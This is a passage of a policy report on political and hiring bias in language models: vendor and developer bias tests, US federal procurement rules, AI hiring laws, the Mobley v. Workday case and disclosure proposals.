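A score of zero means that the model recommends buying as often as selling when the arguments balance. An accurate forecaster might not score zero. If 55% of these shares are going to rise and nothing else distinguishes them, the best guess is "buy" every time, because balanced arguments don't change the prior. A forecaster who always says "buy" scores +1 and is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for one who scores zero by tossing a coin.

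Zero is also an average over all the companies, so a model that always recommended buying technology shares and selling an equal number of energy shares would score zero. Calibration switched Qwen3-8B's advice on JPMorgan Chase and NVIDIA from "buy" to "sell", but nothing suggested that selling was the better choice. The researchers treat zero as a reference point and say that the right setting may depend on the investor's mandate and on market conditions. Some settings did well in their 28-week simulated portfolio, but the simulation ignored trading costs and was too short to identify the best setting.

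### What should an organisation aim for?

Neutrality appeals most to organisations that serve people who disagree, such as a ministry or a pension fund with a varied membership. But someone has to choose the midpoint between their views, and a briefing that gives equal space to a well-supported finding and a weak one misleads its reader.

Broestl and colleagues set neutrality aside and argue that a firm should choose its assistant's perspective deliberately. They describe three options:

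- A supportive assistant follows the firm's own mission and values. This keeps advice consistent, but it can also make a bad decision by management look justified and discourage staff from objecting.
- An adversarial assistant tests how the firm applies its values, for example by raising privacy risks when a manager wants to rush a launch. Staff may come to leave the objections to the software, and constant criticism can strain a team.
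- A diverse assistant sets out several legitimate views. For a budget, it might argue in turn for shareholders, staff training, customers and the environment. Managers may then put off the decision or pick whichever view suits them.

They suggest the supportive approach for established firms with strong ethical governance, the adversarial one for firms that want change, and the diverse one where the stakes are high and values legitimately conflict. They base these suggestions on reasoning and report no experiment that compares the three.

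Aligning a model with the organisation's own values assumes that the organisation has written them down, and Foster says most firms haven't. Past decisions are a risky substitute. The German credit decisions, for example, gave noticeable weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. When Weller and Barkett put the weights from those decisions in the prompt, the models gave more weight to ordinary financial factors, such as the state of the applicant's current account. But the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and rose in none. That is welcome here, but it isn't clear whether the cause was training against discrimination or a limited ability to follow an unfamiliar policy. If it was the latter, the models might also fail to follow a lender's unusual but lawful policy.

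The organisation can resolve much of this dispute by setting a separate target for each part of an answer. For facts and probabilities, the target is accuracy, whatever the firm's values. For trade-offs, the weights should come from whoever has the authority to set them. If that person is the reader, the model can show how the recommendation depends on the weights. In the minimum wage example, a rise worth €100 million a year to workers is forecast to eliminate 2,000 jobs. The briefing could show the minister that the rise is worthwhile unless each lost job counts as a loss of more than €50,000 a year, and that this threshold drops to €25,000 if the forecast is 4,000 jobs.

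## What do developers, vendors and employers have to disclose?

An organisation can test the tools its staff use, but it often doesn't know how they were built. Suppose a retailer buys hiring software from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, and the vendor knows what instructions it added. The retailer may see only the scores, and an applicant may not know that software screened their résumé.

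### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It marked answers down if they presented political opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully, amplified the user's slant, dismissed the user's view or refused without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

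OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The order depends on the definition of bias. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses, while Gemini wasn't among the top four on that measure.

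Claude was grading its own answers along with its competitors', so Anthropic checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models were consistent, but both could miss the same problems. The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

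Both tests are weak evidence about how a model scores résumés or makes forecasts. A model could get full marks for writing equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, yet overestimate the job losses in every briefing. The test conditions also differ from workplace use. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions from its own chat service, which tell the model to be balanced. Firms that build products on Claude don't have to use those instructions and can configure the model to reflect their own values. OpenAI's test left out web search, which analysts often need.

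Developers have since released newer models. Anthropic has reported a political-bias assessment for each of its models since February 2025, so a buyer should look for the latest result in the *system card*, the document where a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

### What vendors must tell the US government

*Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) directed US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models are nonpartisan and do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this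 visibility condition by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results.

The budget office put this into practice in December 2025. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

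If the planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, such as the hidden instructions, bias test results, or details of any training outside the United States and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also ask a vendor that resells another company's model what controls the vendor added. Agencies must request information about a model even when it is one part of a larger product.

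The memo took effect immediately for new contracts, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026 and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for the whole federal government, has proposed a contract clause on AI. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares the first two drafts. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, which included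 the wording on unbiased AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The government may also run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

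The clause covers AI that the government buys, but generally not AI that a contractor uses internally. If a consultancy uses a chatbot to draft a policy briefing and delivers only the briefing, the clause normally does not apply. No federal purchasing rule covers how agencies use AI to judge bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

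### Is a neutrality rule a good idea?

The order's justification is that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Buyers set quality standards for other products, and an agency that serves people of every political view has good reason to care about slant. The required documents may also show which instructions a vendor added, which could help even officials who have no interest in the political dispute.

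The order's definition of neutrality is harder to defend. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order treats support for the government's position on contested issues, including DEI, as part of being unbiased. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts, though researchers study both empirically. A vendor could reasonably worry that an accurate summary of that research would break the rule. The budget office's memo reduces this problem by leaving DEI out of its definition, but the order still applies.

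The memo's enforcement is also weak. Hickok (2026) objects on the legal site Lawfare that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors will probably submit the tests they already have, which are mostly chat tests.

The ban on partisan judgements also covers only those that a developer encodes *intentionally*. Most of the leans described so far seem to be side effects of training. If a model gives unemployment more weight than inflation because of its training text, that weighting is neither intentional nor a factual error, so the model could comply with both principles and still set a minister's priorities for her.

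### What employers must tell applicants

Hiring law is more demanding, but it varies from place to place and much of it is new.

| Place | Main requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Vendors document a tool's accuracy and risks, and employers tell applicants about its use | Duties reportedly delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| New York City | Yearly bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
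| Illinois | Notice that AI is used in hiring, and no discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| California | No discrimination through automated tools, and records kept for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Colorado | Developers tell employers about discrimination risks, and employers tell applicants | Passed in 2024, then postponed to June 2026 and open to further revision |
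| Connecticut | Employers can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim | In force since October 2026 |

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that covers disclosure at every step from developer to vendor to employer to applicant. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to describe each model to the firms that build on it, including the type and origin of its training data. Free open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, so a vendor that builds on a small open model may receive very little information. What vendors must tell employers, and employers must tell applicants, depends on the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment. Those rules have been delayed.

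New York City's audit is the most specific requirement. An independent auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law applies only when the tool's output replaces human judgement or largely determines the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this condition.

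*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day. But enforcement has been light. A state audit in December 2025 found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where city officials had found only one.

California's rules also affect vendors, who may count as the employer's agents under the state's anti-discrimination law, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*. An American court is now considering how far a vendor's responsibility as an agent goes.

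### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate, and the case isn't specifically about language models.

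According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be sued as an agent of employers. The court's reason was that employers had plausibly handed Workday part of the job of rejecting candidates. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring claims over tools that disadvantage older people in practice, HR Dive reports.

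Her ruling of 22 June 2026 went further. It means Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The judge also allowed a claim that the software treats medical leave and similar patterns as signs of disability. If the claim succeeds, a vendor could be responsible for how its tool treats career gaps, even if no employer asked the vendor to penalise them.

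In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages older applicants, even if employers give the system's recommendations different weight.

Workday asked the judge to break up that group on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the group. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

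Workday's point about configuration has some merit, since a model's judgements can change with its instructions. But a bias could also come from the part of the system that all customers share, and affect every one of them. To find out, someone would have to run the same applications through several customers' configurations, which an applicant can't do.

The dispute over who belongs in the group shows that applicants may not know they qualify to join a case if nobody tells them a tool was used. To join this one, they must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI, but rejection emails seldom mention that. The court had to order Workday to list the customers that had enabled the features.

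A second case could give applicants access to their scores. In January 2026 two people sued Eightfold, whose software rates an applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. According to National Law Review, they argue that these ratings are consumer reports, like credit reports. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains that if a court agrees, employers would have to tell applicants about the report in advance, get their written permission and give them a copy before rejecting them. A copy would help applicants correct a wrong date or a missing qualification, but it wouldn't show how much a career gap had lowered their score.

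### Leans that hiring law misses

Hiring laws mostly protect listed characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, so an audit that compares selection rates between those groups can miss a bias against an opinion. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for jobs, and a tool normally selects 30% of each group. In each group, 20 people mention support for a political cause. The tool would normally select six of them but rejects all 20, so it selects 1,494 men and 1,494 women instead of 1,500 of each. The ratio of the two selection rates is still 1.

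If a decision model built on a Chinese foundation model rejected every applicant who supports independence for Xinjiang, it would be rejecting them for their political opinions. US federal law doesn't generally stop private employers from doing this, although some state and city laws do. An employer might therefore have no legal duty to check the model for such a bias, even one it never wanted.

A model's preference for résumés in its own style could become unlawful if older applicants or those of one national origin used the employer's chatbot less often and lost interviews as a result. If the preference had no link to a protected group, an audit would find nothing wrong.

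Selection rates and paired tests can give conflicting results, even for protected groups, as the Stanford data on real applicants showed. A thorough disclosure would therefore include both.

### Duties in investment research

The rules for investment research are stricter on authorship and sources than on AI. The EU's rules on investment recommendations require firms to separate facts from estimates and opinions, and to summarise the valuation method and its main assumptions. They don't require a firm to name the model that drafted a paragraph. In 2024 ESMA told firms to be transparent with clients about the role of AI in investment decisions, but this broad duty doesn't require a label on each report.

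The AI Act adds few disclosure requirements for investment research or policy analysis. Neither is on its list of high-risk uses, which does include recruitment and consumer credit. The Act requires a label on AI-generated text if the text informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most research notes would qualify for that exception, even though reviewers often leave the model's slant in the text.

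In the United States, analysts must certify that a report accurately reflects their personal views of the company. An analyst who leaves a model's paragraph on climate risk in her report is therefore certifying that it reflects her own views. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, said in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, so a firm has to supervise the content however its staff produced it. The CFA Institute's professional standards similarly require members to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation and to distinguish fact from opinion, whatever tools they use.

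India's securities regulator has gone further and, since 2025, has required research analysts to tell clients how much they use AI. But a general statement in a client agreement doesn't show whether analysts used a model to check spelling or to choose which risks to mention. Li and Yu needed a detector to find AI-written text in brokers' reports, which suggests few of those reports labelled it.

### Proposals

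A simple improvement would be for vendors to name the foundation model, and its version, beneath every product. An employer that uses two vendors to get a second opinion could then see whether both rely on the same model. Buyers would also know what to test, though they couldn't infer a product's lean from the name alone. Two suppliers' products built on the same small Qwen model differed widely in their treatment of China. Vendors may object that the name is a trade secret or that they switch models often, but frequent switching makes the information more useful to a customer, whose last test may be out of date.

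Buyers can also write such duties into their contracts without waiting for a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector. Buyers could copy one useful term from the GSA clause, which requires notice within seven days when a change increases bias. However, the contractor has to detect the increase first, so a buyer would be safer asking for notice of every change of model or instructions. Small employers have less bargaining power than the US government and would probably need standard terms that many customers could demand together.

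The most useful disclosure would describe the task the model was used for. A vendor of hiring software could report how often its tool's decision changed when only the name on a résumé changed, how many pairs of résumés it tested, and which model and instructions it used. A research note could say in two sentences that a language model summarised the company's filing and drafted the section on climate risk, and that the analyst checked the summary against the filing and set the valuation herself. A policy briefing should also state how much weight its recommendation gives each consideration and who chose those weights.

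### Does disclosure change what people do?

In the European Commission's experiment, a warning about a discriminatory model made no measurable difference to people's decisions. Recognising the chatbot's bias made no measurable difference in the budget experiment either. People in both experiments weren't told how large the bias was, which might have helped them correct for it, and a notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives even less information.

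Labels can also make people discount good work. If clients trust a research note less because a model helped write it, analysts have a reason to hide their use of AI, particularly where nobody checks. If every document carried a label, readers would probably soon stop noticing it.

Disclosure is more likely to work when it reaches someone with other options and time to use them. A recruiter with 200 files to read can do little with a notice on the screen, but the purchasing manager who chose the software could have compared three vendors' test results, rejected one vendor and asked another to fix its tool before it scored any applicants.
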